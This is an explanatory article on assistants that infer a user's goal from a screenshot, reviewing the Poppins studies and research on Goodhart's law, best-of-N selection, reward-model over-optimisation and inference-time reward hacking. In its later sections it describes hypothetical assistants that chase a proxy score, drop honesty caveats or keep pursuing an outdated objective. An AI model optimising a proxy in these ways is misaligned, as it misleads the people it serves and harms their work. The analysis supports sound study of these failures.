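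Lam and colleagues think users should be able to state their goals, but people often find it hard to put a goal into words or don't know what the model could do for them. One participant in their lab study used language models only for tasks "where I can clearly explain what I want to do".

The method infers a person's goal at the moment of use instead of modelling their long-term aims. Lam and colleagues compare this to calculus, where a curve looks like a straight line over a short enough stretch. One weakness is that a single screenshot of the student's draft wouldn't show the deletions, just as a single point on a curve doesn't show which way the curve is heading. Lam and colleagues deliberately used one snapshot to find out how little information would be enough, and they suggest trajectories as an improvement.

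### From a screenshot to an objective

The input can be text, a screenshot or a file. A prompt then takes a language model through several questions:

1. Which application is the user in, and are they writing this content, reviewing it or just reading it?
2. What genre is it, how close is it to completion, and what do people usually want at that stage?
3. Who is the intended audience, and what would an ideal version contain that this one lacks?
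4. How would the user react to different kinds of help, such as a grammar checker or an adviser on structure?

After each step, the model writes down its current list of goals and revises it. It ends with a few goals that overlap as little as possible. Each becomes an objective with a name, a one- or two-sentence description, and a weight from 1 to 10. For a draft of the paper itself, the objectives included "Strengthen the narrative argument" (weight 9) and "Clarify the technical architecture" (weight 7).

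Most of these questions are about what people with this kind of document tend to want. That is reasonable when the only evidence is one screenshot, but it favours common goals over unusual ones such as withdrawing a claim, as a language model's prior does.

An objective in this format has a weight, which estimates how important the goal is to the user, but no field for the probability that the user has that goal. Suppose the model gives the student's page limit a weight of 9, clarity 7 and withdrawing the claim 6. The system pursues the highest-weighted objective by default, so it would work on the page limit. In the earlier example, though, the probabilities of these goals after the student opened the data file were 14%, 11% and 75%. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 1.3, 0.8 and 4.5, which puts withdrawing the claim far ahead.

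Designers can also change the time horizon in the prompt. An objective for the next minute might be to delete other uses of an outdated system name, while one for many weeks might be to improve the clarity of the user's academic writing. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the horizon can change an assistant's suggestions. Late one night, Sapkota was looking at a health and safety monitoring service for families. An assistant working from recent behaviour suggested comparing products or bookmarking some features. The paper's system, Tempo, which infers long-term goals from a week or more of screenshots, connected the browsing to Sapkota's ties to family abroad and to an approaching deadline. It suggested setting aside 30 minutes to finish the evaluation and sending Sapkota's parents an update. Tempo's suggestion is more thoughtful, but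 it depends on a longer chain of guesses.

### Steering what the model writes and which attempt it keeps

The chosen objective goes into two prompts. The first asks a model to generate something, such as feedback on a draft, and the objective is placed ahead of the usual instructions. The second asks a model to score each result from 0 to 1 for how relevant and helpful it is for accomplishing the goal. The system then keeps the best one:

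output = the candidate among x₁, …, x_N with the highest score(x, objective)

The underlying model does not change, so all the optimisation comes from prompting and selection. Selection can still be quite strong. If no scores tie, the best of ten candidates will on average score higher than about 91% of what the generator would produce, and the best of 100 higher than about 99%.

In the student's case, the objective "Bring the draft down to eight pages" would lead the generator to suggest cuts rather than make general comments. The evaluator would then rank a suggestion that saves half a page above one that corrects the abstract. The abridged scoring prompt that Lam and colleagues publish includes the objective and the candidate but not the user's document. Neither step checks whether the objective is right, so if the student was really withdrawing the claim, generating more candidates would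 only produce better ways to save space.

Lam and colleagues built this method into Poppins, a browser extension and web application. One version, Poppins-experts, simulates suitable experts who give feedback, brainstorm or edit individual lines. The other, Poppins-tools, designs and programs a small interactive tool for the task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 inferred the objectives and generated most of the output, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code for the tools. GPT-4o mini, a different company's model, scored the candidates to make the evaluation more independent of the generator. The process took one to three minutes, much longer than an ordinary chat reply, but these are 2025 models, and current ones would probably be faster and produce better results.

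### One case from start to finish

Lam and colleagues illustrate the process with a user called Mary, who is revising the system section of a conference paper in Overleaf, an online editor. She has looked at the section for so long that she can't tell whether it makes sense.

1. Mary clicks a button in the extension, which captures the visible page and its text.
2. Poppins infers two goals, "Enhance technical clarity" with a weight of 9 and "Strengthen evaluation presentation" with a weight of 8, and adopts the first.
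3. With this objective in its prompt, the generator proposes a technical writing specialist, a systems architecture expert and a researcher in human-AI interaction. A web search supplies each with background material, such as relevant papers.
4. The evaluator picks the format that best suits the goal, which here is feedback.
5. Mary presses "Run". The simulated researcher wants the section to be clearer about how the authors measured accuracy and usefulness. The architecture expert wants to know how outside systems would connect to this one, which Mary notes as a topic for the discussion section.

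Mary then switches to Figma, a design program, to draw a diagram of the system. Poppins now infers the objective "Create clear visual representations of the AI system". It considers three tools and builds one that lets her drag labelled blocks around and connect them. When she asks for comments on her diagram, a simulated architect responds that the difference between "goals" and "objectives" is confusing. Mary realises that she has been arranging the terms attractively without showing what happens at each step, and decides to add a worked example.

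The objective in the first half of this case, "Enhance technical clarity", would suit nearly any technical paper. Most of the specific content came later, from the simulated experts and the draft. Poppins only gave advice, and Mary decided what to do with it, so a wrong objective would have wasted a few minutes of her time. An assistant that edited the paper directly could have done more damage.

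In the lab study, one participant brought a science fiction draft. Poppins inferred the objective "Optimize narrative structure and pacing" and built a tool that tracked the characters' emotions. The tool showed that the protagonist came across as proud of her profession, which the writer hadn't intended and wanted to check. This was useful but had little to do with pacing, so an objective can evidently lead to good help without describing exactly what the user needs.

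### How people rated the objectives and the help

Lam and colleagues tested the method in two survey studies. In the first, 14 university students used an extension to take screenshots of their browsers over three days and submitted an average of 11 each. A script picked five screenshots per student, 70 in total, based on whether the task would benefit from AI help, whether the screenshot gave enough context to understand the task, and how varied each student's tasks were.

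In the second, 205 people recruited online each uploaded two screenshots of moments when AI might have helped them. Their tasks ranged from creative writing to financial planning.

In both studies, participants rated the highest-weighted objective for accuracy and usefulness on scales from −3 to 3. They then compared pairs of descriptions of suitable experts, tool designs, and feedback on their work. One output in each pair was generated with an objective and the other by plain Claude Sonnet 3.7, and participants didn't know which was which.

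| | 14 students | 205 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy of the top objective | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Mean usefulness of the top objective | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| Rated "accurate" or "very accurate" | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Rated "useful" or "very useful" | 75.0% | 79.8% |
| Preferred experts generated with an objective | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Preferred tool designs generated with an objective | 73.2% | 66.3% |
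| Preferred feedback generated with an objective | 71.4% | 66.1% |

If the objective made no difference, people would have preferred each version about half the time. They preferred the version with the objective more often than that, so the method helped, and across a wide range of tasks. The advantage was smallest for feedback, the output closest to help a person could use straight away. In the larger study, people still preferred the plain model's feedback in about a third of cases.

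The accuracy ratings are harder to interpret because nobody rated a generic objective, or one inferred for a different user, for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the score reflects insight into the particular person. For example, most people writing a technical paper would probably give "Enhance technical clarity" a good rating.

Both studies also selected moments when help would be useful. The script picked tasks that would benefit from it, and the online participants were asked for similar moments. An assistant that watches someone all day also sees many moments when they need no help. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have favoured screenshots of tasks where they expected AI to be useful. The researchers wanted tasks that mattered to the participants, which makes sense for judging the quality of help but gives little idea of how accurate the objectives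 would be at a random moment.

### Whether the assistant's first choice was the right one

In a harder test of the objectives, participants in the larger study saw the three with the highest weights in random order and either chose the most important goal for their task or wrote their own. They chose the highest-weighted objective in 42.9% of cases, the second in 29.5% and the third in 25.4%. In the remaining 2.2%, they wrote their own.

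People picked the system's top objective 42.9% of the time. Picking at random among the three would have matched it about a third of the time, so the weights carried only a little information. People can also consider an objective accurate without thinking it the most important. They rated 76.6% of the top objectives accurate or very accurate, so in at least a third of cases they rated the top objective that way but chose a different goal.

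The fact that 97.8% of participants picked from the list is weaker evidence than it seems, because choosing a listed goal takes one click, while writing one takes thought and typing, and these were paid participants working through a survey. Lam and colleagues also noticed in the lab that people were quick to confirm a suggested goal unless it was clearly wrong. Still, the result suggests that a short list usually contains something the user will accept, which is a good reason to offer a list.

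The study then generated its outputs from the goal that the participant had picked. The win rates of 66% to 71% therefore apply to an assistant that shows people three goals and asks them to choose. An assistant that pursued its first choice without asking would have worked towards a different goal from the participant's in 57% of cases. Some of those goals would still have led to useful help, since all three were meant to be plausible, but the study didn't measure how useful that help would have been.

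The smaller study is better evidence for an assistant that doesn't ask, because its participants rated the top objective without choosing among alternatives, and its win rates were higher. However, those comparisons used only four of each student's five screenshots, so the percentages are based on 56 screenshots from 14 people.

Neither study tested what happens when the objective is wrong. In terms of the earlier example, they provide some evidence about p but none about whether badly aimed advice scores 2 or 5. A study could test this by generating help for each person from their third choice, or from a stranger's objective, and comparing it with the plain model's help. If people still preferred the help based on a stranger's objective, the benefit would have to come from something other than understanding the user. Perhaps people like advice that takes a definite angle.

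### What drawing more candidates added

A separate test covered the scoring step. For each task, the system generated 1, 10 or 100 candidates and kept the one that scored highest against the objective. Participants then compared the winners, and the best of 100 beat those from the smaller pools 75.0% of the time in the student study and 57.6% in the larger one.

The student study used only 14 tasks for this test, and judging by its published percentages, the best of ten attempts beat a single attempt in just 5. In the larger study, most of the benefit came from the first ten candidates, and going to 100 added little. Lam and colleagues suggest that ten attempts may already reach the best quality the system can produce, or that the generator's candidates were too similar to each other.

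These results show that the scores carry some information about what people prefer. They don't show how much of that information comes from the inferred objective, because the test didn't include an evaluator that worked without one. An evaluator told simply to pick the best feedback might also have done better than choosing a candidate at random.

### People using Poppins on their own writing

Seventeen students, including the 14 from the screenshot study, each spent an hour in the lab with a piece of their own writing. They first used Poppins-experts and an ordinary chat interface running Claude Sonnet 3.7, in random order, and then tried Poppins-tools.

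Fourteen of the 17 rated the help from Poppins-experts useful or very useful, compared with 11 each for the chat interface and Poppins-tools. Average ratings for overall quality rose from 1.41 with chat to 2.0 with Poppins-experts. The differences in usefulness (1.65 against 1.88) and relevance (2.18 against 2.29) could be due to chance. Even the difference in quality is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that Poppins couldn't be worse.

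One participant, a doctoral student in bioengineering, found that some suggestions matched what academic advisers had already said about the same proposal. Another liked being able to think about what kind of feedback to get instead of how to word a prompt. The science fiction writer was surprised when a simulated expert recommended making the characters less consistent, and didn't think an AI would normally say that.

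However, participants mostly credited the experts for the improvement. Poppins-experts differed from the chat interface in its simulated specialists, background from web searches and ready-made formats, as well as its inferred objective, so the lab study can't separate their effects. The experts also made some participants more wary. One objected to attributing a quotation to an expert who had never said it.

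Eleven participants preferred Poppins-experts and six preferred Poppins-tools. Many in the first group wanted written feedback rather than an interactive tool, however well the tool matched their goal. An objective such as "strengthen the argument" specifies what to improve but not what form the help should take, and the developers of Poppins had largely chosen that form in advance.

### When the plain model did better

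In Lam and colleagues' study, the cases where people preferred the plain model's tool designs were mostly early-stage work and simple, practical tasks, especially brainstorming and understanding a text. For a writer working on characters, the plain model might propose a generator for character voices, while the version with an objective would propose a framework for character development. Someone just starting a story may well want a few voices to try and have no characters yet to put in a framework.

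The prompt may be partly responsible. Its question is what an ideal version of the work would contain and what is missing, which suits a nearly finished draft. Early on, almost everything is missing, so the question is likely to produce ambitious goals when the user only wants to get started. Lam and colleagues found no similar pattern for feedback. People's preferences between versions of the feedback didn't depend consistently on the task or subject, so they may depend more on the person.

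### Whether preferring the help means it helped

All these studies asked people what they preferred, and none checked whether anyone's paper, proposal or story got better, which would have been hard to do in an hour-long session. But what people prefer can differ from what improves their work. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked people to write a paragraph expressing an opinion and then edit an AI version of it until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Yet the paper is about how such assistance distorts readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions, so a writer can sincerely prefer a text that misleads readers about what the writer thinks.

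People's accounts of why they want help can be unreliable too. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices between situations in which they might want help with drafting. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it didn't predict their choices at all. The effort of composing the text was the strongest predictor. A system built on their stated reasons correctly predicted 57.7% of their choices, and one built on their behaviour 61.3%. That modest difference is a reason to trust the head-to-head comparisons in the Poppins studies somewhat more than the ratings of how useful a goal was.

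### Objectives that users can see and edit

Poppins displays its objective, which the user can change before or after seeing the output, whereas people who use a model can't see its training objective. Lam and colleagues consider this an important advantage, because every model pursues some objective and users can at least correct one they can see. The display made people feel more in control. Of the 17 lab participants, 12 said they had sufficient or very sufficient control with Poppins-experts and 13 with Poppins-tools, compared with nine for the chat interface.

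Participants often didn't use the control they had. Some hovered over parts of the interface or said aloud that they wanted to change something, then left it alone. Lam and colleagues write that "Control in principle does not map to control in practice". They point to practical obstacles, since editing took several clicks and building a new tool could take minutes.

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people interfaces that Claude had generated for tasks such as planning an event, and asked what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes. One wanted to click into a budget pie chart for more detail, another wanted a plain list instead, and a third saw no point in showing the proportions. Most of these wishes would probably have stayed unspoken if nobody had asked. Participants said that a polished design looked finished, so changing it didn't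 occur to them, and that seeing one version made others harder to imagine. Some also feared that asking for a small change would make the system redo everything.

The student would face these obstacles too. If the assistant has already produced a neatly shortened draft under the heading "Meet the page limit", the student may correct a sentence or two without changing the heading. Kim and colleagues suggest showing a rough sketch first, offering alternatives, and marking where the system made a choice. In a later study with 12 people, reactions to such prompts varied more between people than between tasks, so no single way of asking is likely to suit everyone.

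Showing users the evidence for an inferred goal makes the goal easier to correct. Tempo, which infers long-term goals, arranges its inferences in four levels, from individual events on the screen to broad aims. It once took Sapkota's Slack messages about ethics paperwork and coordinating papers as evidence that Sapkota wanted to become more visible in the research community. Sapkota could open the goal, see that it was based on administrative work, and remove that activity. Tempo then regrouped the evidence and merged two of the goals it had inferred. It keeps users' edits as constraints, so later inferences can't overwrite them.

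Sapkota and colleagues had 14 people use Tempo for a week and then edit its inferences in two formats. When each goal appeared with its supporting activities and actions, 93% said the format was transparent enough, compared with 43% when each goal appeared with the raw screenshots behind it. The two formats also showed goals from different versions of the system, which may have affected the ratings. With screenshots alone, people could often tell that a goal was wrong but not where the error arose.

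Users may recognise that an inferred goal is wrong without knowing the right one. One participant said of a mistaken goal, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted the system to offer several replacements. An assistant can do this more easily if it keeps its second and third guesses. Instead of giving the student an empty box, it could offer "Clarify the argument" and, if it was among the guesses, "Withdraw the claim about older adults" alongside the page limit.

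Visible objectives might also help with an older problem, that people dislike software that keeps changing. In *The Interface of Theseus*, Bernstein (2026) expects systems to combine inferred objectives with fast programming agents to build whole disposable interfaces on demand. Someone choosing a laptop might get a simulation of how a favourite game would run on each model. Bernstein, who also worked on Poppins, acknowledges that earlier attempts at adaptive software mostly failed. Microsoft, for example, abandoned its self-rearranging menus after users complained that they were unpredictable. Bernstein thinks people will put up with unfamiliar interfaces if they are useful enough, as they did with the confusing file-sharing program Napster. Lam and colleagues add that the old systems moved a fixed set of functions around, whereas Poppins makes something new for a purpose the user can read.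 Evidence from the lab sessions is mixed. Several participants were delighted by tools they would never have thought to ask for, but one, who was translating manga, wanted to keep the tool and use it again.

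## What goes wrong when the assistant optimises for a wrong or narrow goal

An assistant can turn an inferred goal into a clear objective, pursue it competently, and still leave the student with a worse paper. This happens when the objective doesn't match what the student wants, which can come about in four ways:

- **The wrong goal.** The student is withdrawing the claim about older adults, but the assistant infers that the paper is too long. It trims the footnotes and leaves the claim in the abstract.
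- **One goal out of several.** The student does need to get down to eight pages, but also wants an honest paper. The assistant reaches eight pages by cutting the paragraph about the small sample.
- **The wrong timescale.** The student wants eight pages by the deadline in three weeks. Tonight they only want a rough draft for their supervisor, who may ask for a different argument. The assistant spends the evening compressing sentences that might not survive the week.
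- **A goal that has changed.** On Monday the limit was eight pages. On Wednesday the conference raises it to ten and the student starts restoring material. The assistant is still working from Monday's objective, so it cuts the restored paragraphs.

The student would probably notice three of these errors fairly soon. The goal "meet the page limit" looks wrong to someone who is withdrawing a claim, an assistant that keeps cutting text they have just restored is hard to ignore, and premature polishing is at least visible. The student could much more easily miss that the assistant is pursuing only one of their several goals.

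### Why people miss an omitted goal

Suppose the assistant displays the objective "Bring the draft down to eight pages" and asks the student to confirm it. The student says yes because it is true, and doesn't think to mention honesty because they never considered giving it up. The confirmation may make things worse if the assistant treats the objective as a complete account of what the student wants. The accuracy ratings in the Poppins studies have the same limitation, because participants rated what the objective contained and not what it left out.

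Language models are not very good at supplying these unstated requirements. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen partly because the worse answer often looked better by being longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. Some judges first wrote a *rubric*, a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, then used it to choose between the answers. They were right about 58% of the time. Rubrics written by people raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

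The human rubrics included requirements that the instructions only implied. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents has to avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes. More computing power did little to improve the models' own rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that model-written rubrics favour surface features such as format and length and neglect implicit requirements such as feasibility and safety. A rubric with this bias could reward page count and neglect honesty.

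The student can't realistically solve this by writing everything down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives to business contracts, which routinely omit things because a complete contract would be impossible or too expensive to write. An objective of one or two sentences will always leave out most of what the student cares about, so the important question is how much damage the omissions do when the assistant optimises for it.

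### Goodhart's law

A familiar answer is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often treat as one.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus a random error, so choosing the option with the highest measurement selects partly for a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. If an assistant picks the draft with the highest readability score, that draft is probably more readable than average, but less readable than its score suggests.

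*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its relationship to the goal no longer holds. Cutting the student's paper from twelve pages to eight may improve it, because repetitions are the easiest things to cut. If the assistant concluded that shorter is better and kept cutting to four pages, it would have to remove the methods.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. For example, the assistant could get the paper to eight pages by shrinking the font and margins. The page count would fall, but the conference would be no more likely to accept the format.

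In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. If other researchers knew that the assistant scored drafts by the number of relevant papers cited, those researchers could fill their abstracts with popular keywords so that the assistant recommended their work.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for it. Both are right in a sense. An assistant can use Bayes' rule to lower its estimate of how good the top-scoring draft is. But if every draft's score is equally noisy, the correction lowers all the high scores in proportion, and the same draft still comes first.

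### Choosing the best of N drafts

Poppins chose its output with a method usually called *best-of-N* selection (N is the number of candidates), which lets us calculate these effects. Here the candidates are drafts, and their score is the proxy.

Measure both the proxy score and the true value to the student in standard deviations above or below the average draft. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution (both are bell curves, and they are related by a straight line plus noise) with correlation r. A draft that scores z on the proxy then has an expected true value of r × z, so

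expected gain in true value = r × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

The expected maximum is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

| | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected proxy score of the chosen draft | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Expected true value if r = 0.7 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.76 |
| Expected true value if r = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected true value if r = −0.2 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.50 |

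With a correlation of 0.7, more search improves the chosen draft, but the draft is always worse than its score suggests. The gap grows from 0.46 to 0.75 as N rises. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it does harm only if someone takes the score literally.

With a correlation of −0.2, each extra draft the assistant chooses from makes the expected result worse, so it would do better to pick one at random. A developer who looked at a dozen drafts would probably not notice a correlation this weak. It could arise if the student is withdrawing the claim and the drafts that save the most space tend to drop the explanation of why the result may not apply to older adults.

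An assistant with the wrong goal can still help by accident. For example, cutting for length often improves clarity too. If the inferred goal is unrelated to the real one, the correlation between them is about zero and the search only wastes effort. The correlation is negative and the search harmful when pursuing the inferred goal uses up something the student needs for another purpose.

The formula also relies on errors staying moderate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. If the errors are occasionally enormous, and more extreme than the real differences in value, a higher score among the top-scoring candidates can mean a lower true value. For example, a judge might usually be about right but occasionally give a near-perfect score to a draft with an invented reference. A search through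 a hundred drafts is much more likely to find such a draft than a search through five.

### Omitted values and a limited number of words

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives that leave out something a person values. In their model, the person cares about L attributes of the world, and the machine's objective mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They assume that:

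- the person always prefers more of each attribute, and the objective rises with every attribute it mentions;
- resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another;
- the objective never changes, and the machine keeps improving it until it reaches or approaches the best achievable value.

If the process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because the machine can take resources from any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum and move them to something the objective includes.

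The main theorem gives the conditions under which this is certain to leave the person worse off. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Diminishing returns, where each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before, can be enough to meet the second condition. The result holds whatever optimisation method the machine uses and whichever attributes the objective includes.

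Suppose the conference allows 200 words for the student's abstract, which has to cover the result, the method and the limitations. Let the value of each part be the square root of its word count, so that each extra word adds less than the one before. The assistant's objective, "Make the main result clearer", counts only the words about the result.

| Words on result | Words on method | Words on limitations | Value to the student |
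|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 90 | 23.4 |
| 66 | 67 | 67 | 24.5 |
| 120 | 40 | 40 | 23.6 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the objective helps at first, because the original abstract includes too little about the result. After the second row, each further change makes the abstract worse overall, but the assistant's measure keeps rising, so the assistant couldn't tell from its own scores that it should stop. A student who checked the abstract halfway through would have seen an improvement and might reasonably have let the assistant continue.

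The harm in this example is limited because a word count can't go below zero. The value therefore can't fall below 14.1, and the theorem's conclusion about unlimited losses doesn't apply to the abstract itself. The harm also depends on the word limit. If the original had used only 140 words, the assistant could have added 60 about the result without removing anything. But space, time and readers' attention are scarce, so attributes compete in much of office work.

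### Evidence from reward models

The abstract's value rises and then falls, which can't happen in the best-of-N formula with a fixed correlation. Experiments have found both patterns.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied *reward models*, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the "true" scores. They trained smaller models on the large model's choices and used these as proxies to select the best of up to 60,000 answers.

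The proxy scores kept rising with more search, while the true scores rose, peaked and then fell. This is *over-optimisation*, the pursuit of a proxy so hard that the real goal gains little or suffers. For best-of-N, the true score fitted the formula

true score = d × (α − βd), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from what the model would normally produce, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises d only from about 1.2 to 1.9, so over-optimisation by selection tends to set in slowly. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation.

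Gao and colleagues point out that simple noise, the regressional kind of Goodhart effect, would never make the true score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the extremal kind. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 candidates, and asked how much search a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the amount of optimisation or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The experiments closely matched the predicted dependence on data. Once the data are the limiting factor, further search brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation.

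An assistant working from one screenshot has very little evidence about what this student wants from this draft, although its judge may have learned from millions of other people's preferences. By analogy with Aouad and colleagues' result, a hundred candidates can't make up for this lack of evidence.

These experiments also differ from goal inference in that the large reward model's scores were correct by definition, so the only error was in the smaller model's imitation of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimisation can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people intend, which their experiment leaves out. That mismatch is the main problem when an assistant guesses the goal.

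### Model judges at the moment of use

More recent work studies language models that judge candidate answers while someone is waiting for a response. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had received better answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to a single prompt.

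When GPT-5 scored each answer separately, choosing by those scores captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have achieved over random ones. Under the best-of-N formula, this share should equal r, or 27%. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since two thirds of the pairs received identical scores. When GPT-5 compared the answers in the same pairs directly, it captured 61%. Poppins scored its candidates separately, so direct comparisons might have improved its choices.

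Other results are more favourable to choosing from many candidate answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two judge models picked answers that a larger model then graded. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with forty, with no sign of a decline. The grader was also a language model, so the gains are better evidence of the judges' agreement with a stronger model than of user satisfaction.

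*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) helps to reconcile these findings by proving that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the true score can follow only four patterns as search increases: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising and then falling, or falling and then rising. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy relates to the true score. The table's examples with r = 0.7 and r = −0.2 show the first two patterns, and Gao and colleagues found the third.

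Khalaf and colleagues recommend hedging. The system can choose a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. This method is called soft best-of-N. They tested it with a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With more than about 50 candidates, well-tuned hedging gave a true score around 10% higher than always taking the top candidate. But tuning it properly requires some true scores.

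Similar remedies have had mixed success:

- In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a pessimistic selection rule kept improving with more candidates, while ordinary best-of-N rose and fell.
- *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a variant that provably removes the problem but may be too conservative in practice.
- *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that soft selection helped robot-control models modestly, with no single setting best for every kind of error.

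All of these methods help most when the proxy measures the right thing imperfectly. If the proxy consistently conflicts with the true goal, hedging can at best ignore the scores, which returns the student to an average draft. That draft is better than the worst one, but it still doesn't withdraw the claim.

### When the same objective writes and judges

Using a different company's model as the judge, as Poppins did, should reduce errors specific to one model, such as rating its own style too highly. It can't catch an error in the objective, because the generator and the judge use the same one. A competent generator would score highly whether or not the objective was right, so a high score is good evidence only that the draft fits the objective.

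Improving the judge can even make the result worse. Let ρ be the correlation between how well a draft fits the objective and its true value to the student, and let q be the correlation between the judge's score and that fit. If the judge's remaining mistakes are unrelated to the true value, then

r = ρ × q

Suppose ρ is −0.4 because the objective is wrong. A mediocre judge with q = 0.5 gives r = −0.2, and choosing the best of 100 drafts makes the result 0.50 standard deviations worse for the student. A perfect judge gives r = −0.4 and doubles the loss to 1.00 standard deviations. Averaging scores from more judges has a similar effect, because it removes their individual errors and leaves the error they share.

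Lam and colleagues have some evidence of how strongly the objective influences the judge. They observed that the outputs Poppins selected succeeded by strongly reflecting the objective, which was "not necessarily aligned with a generic notion of quality". In a follow-up analysis, they gave the judge a generic prompt without the objective, and its choices agreed only moderately with those of the original judge (kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They reasonably take this as a sign that the objective adds something a generic judge lacks. A generic judge could therefore also provide a partly independent check. If it rates the original judge's top draft very poorly, the assistant has a reason to re-examine the objective.

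Two methods from October 2026 look for missing criteria directly. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model deliberately writes a weak answer that satisfies the current rubric. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists the answer's faults, and another step turns the valid complaints into new criteria. For the student, the weak answer might be an eight-page paper with every caveat removed, and a reviewer unaware of the page limit would probably object that it overclaims.

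*RubricCraft* (2026) compares different attempts at the same task. If the attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers, the rubric is incomplete. For example, two eight-page drafts might score equally well even though only one still mentions the small sample. Comparing the drafts wouldn't reveal this gap if they had all dropped the caveat, so the assistant should include the student's original in the comparison.

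Neither method guarantees a complete list. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that rubrics worked best when a criterion directly addressed the fact that was wrong, and that targeted checks for known types of error did not carry over to errors nobody had anticipated. Both methods also start from the task as given, so they could add honesty to the page-limit objective but would be less likely to reveal that the student didn't care about the page limit.

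### When a narrow objective is the better choice

Given a broad objective such as "Help the student write a good paper", the assistant has to fill in its own idea of a good paper, and it often gives generic advice. A narrow objective produces more specific help, which people in the Poppins studies usually preferred. It may leave more out, but it only needs to last a few minutes, and the student can undo a bad edit.

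Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports part of this case. If the machine leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, and its objective gives the other attributes the same value the person does, any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. Leaving every unmentioned attribute unchanged is generally hard because nobody has a list of them. It is easier in a document, where the instruction "change nothing outside this paragraph" protects the limitations section without anyone having to think of it, although it doesn't protect a caveat inside the paragraph.

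They also show that frequent updates can keep an incomplete objective useful. The objective has to cover what the person currently cares about most, and the machine must make only small changes between updates, without sacrificing other attributes for nothing. With the student's abstract, the student would first ask for a clearer result, then stop or change the objective once the three parts were about equal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* describes a similar practice in business, where the parties sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when they know more.

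An assistant can easily break the limit on how much changes between updates, meaning how much it alters before the student next looks. If it rewrites the whole paper in one minute, it has made a large change, even if its objective was only meant to last for that minute.

A short-lived objective protects well against changes in the user's goal, because it expires before it is badly out of date. It helps less when the objective leaves out something the user values, since one edit can delete the only sentence about the sample size. It can also make the assistant more likely to neglect the user's longer-term goals, because an objective for the next ten minutes doesn't account for what a referee will think in the spring.

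The student can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time, and a missing sentence is harder to notice than a badly written one. They can restore a caveat in a draft, but they can't recall the paper from referees who have already read it. Narrow objectives therefore suit suggestions and small, visible edits in a private draft, but not submitting the paper or emailing the co-authors.

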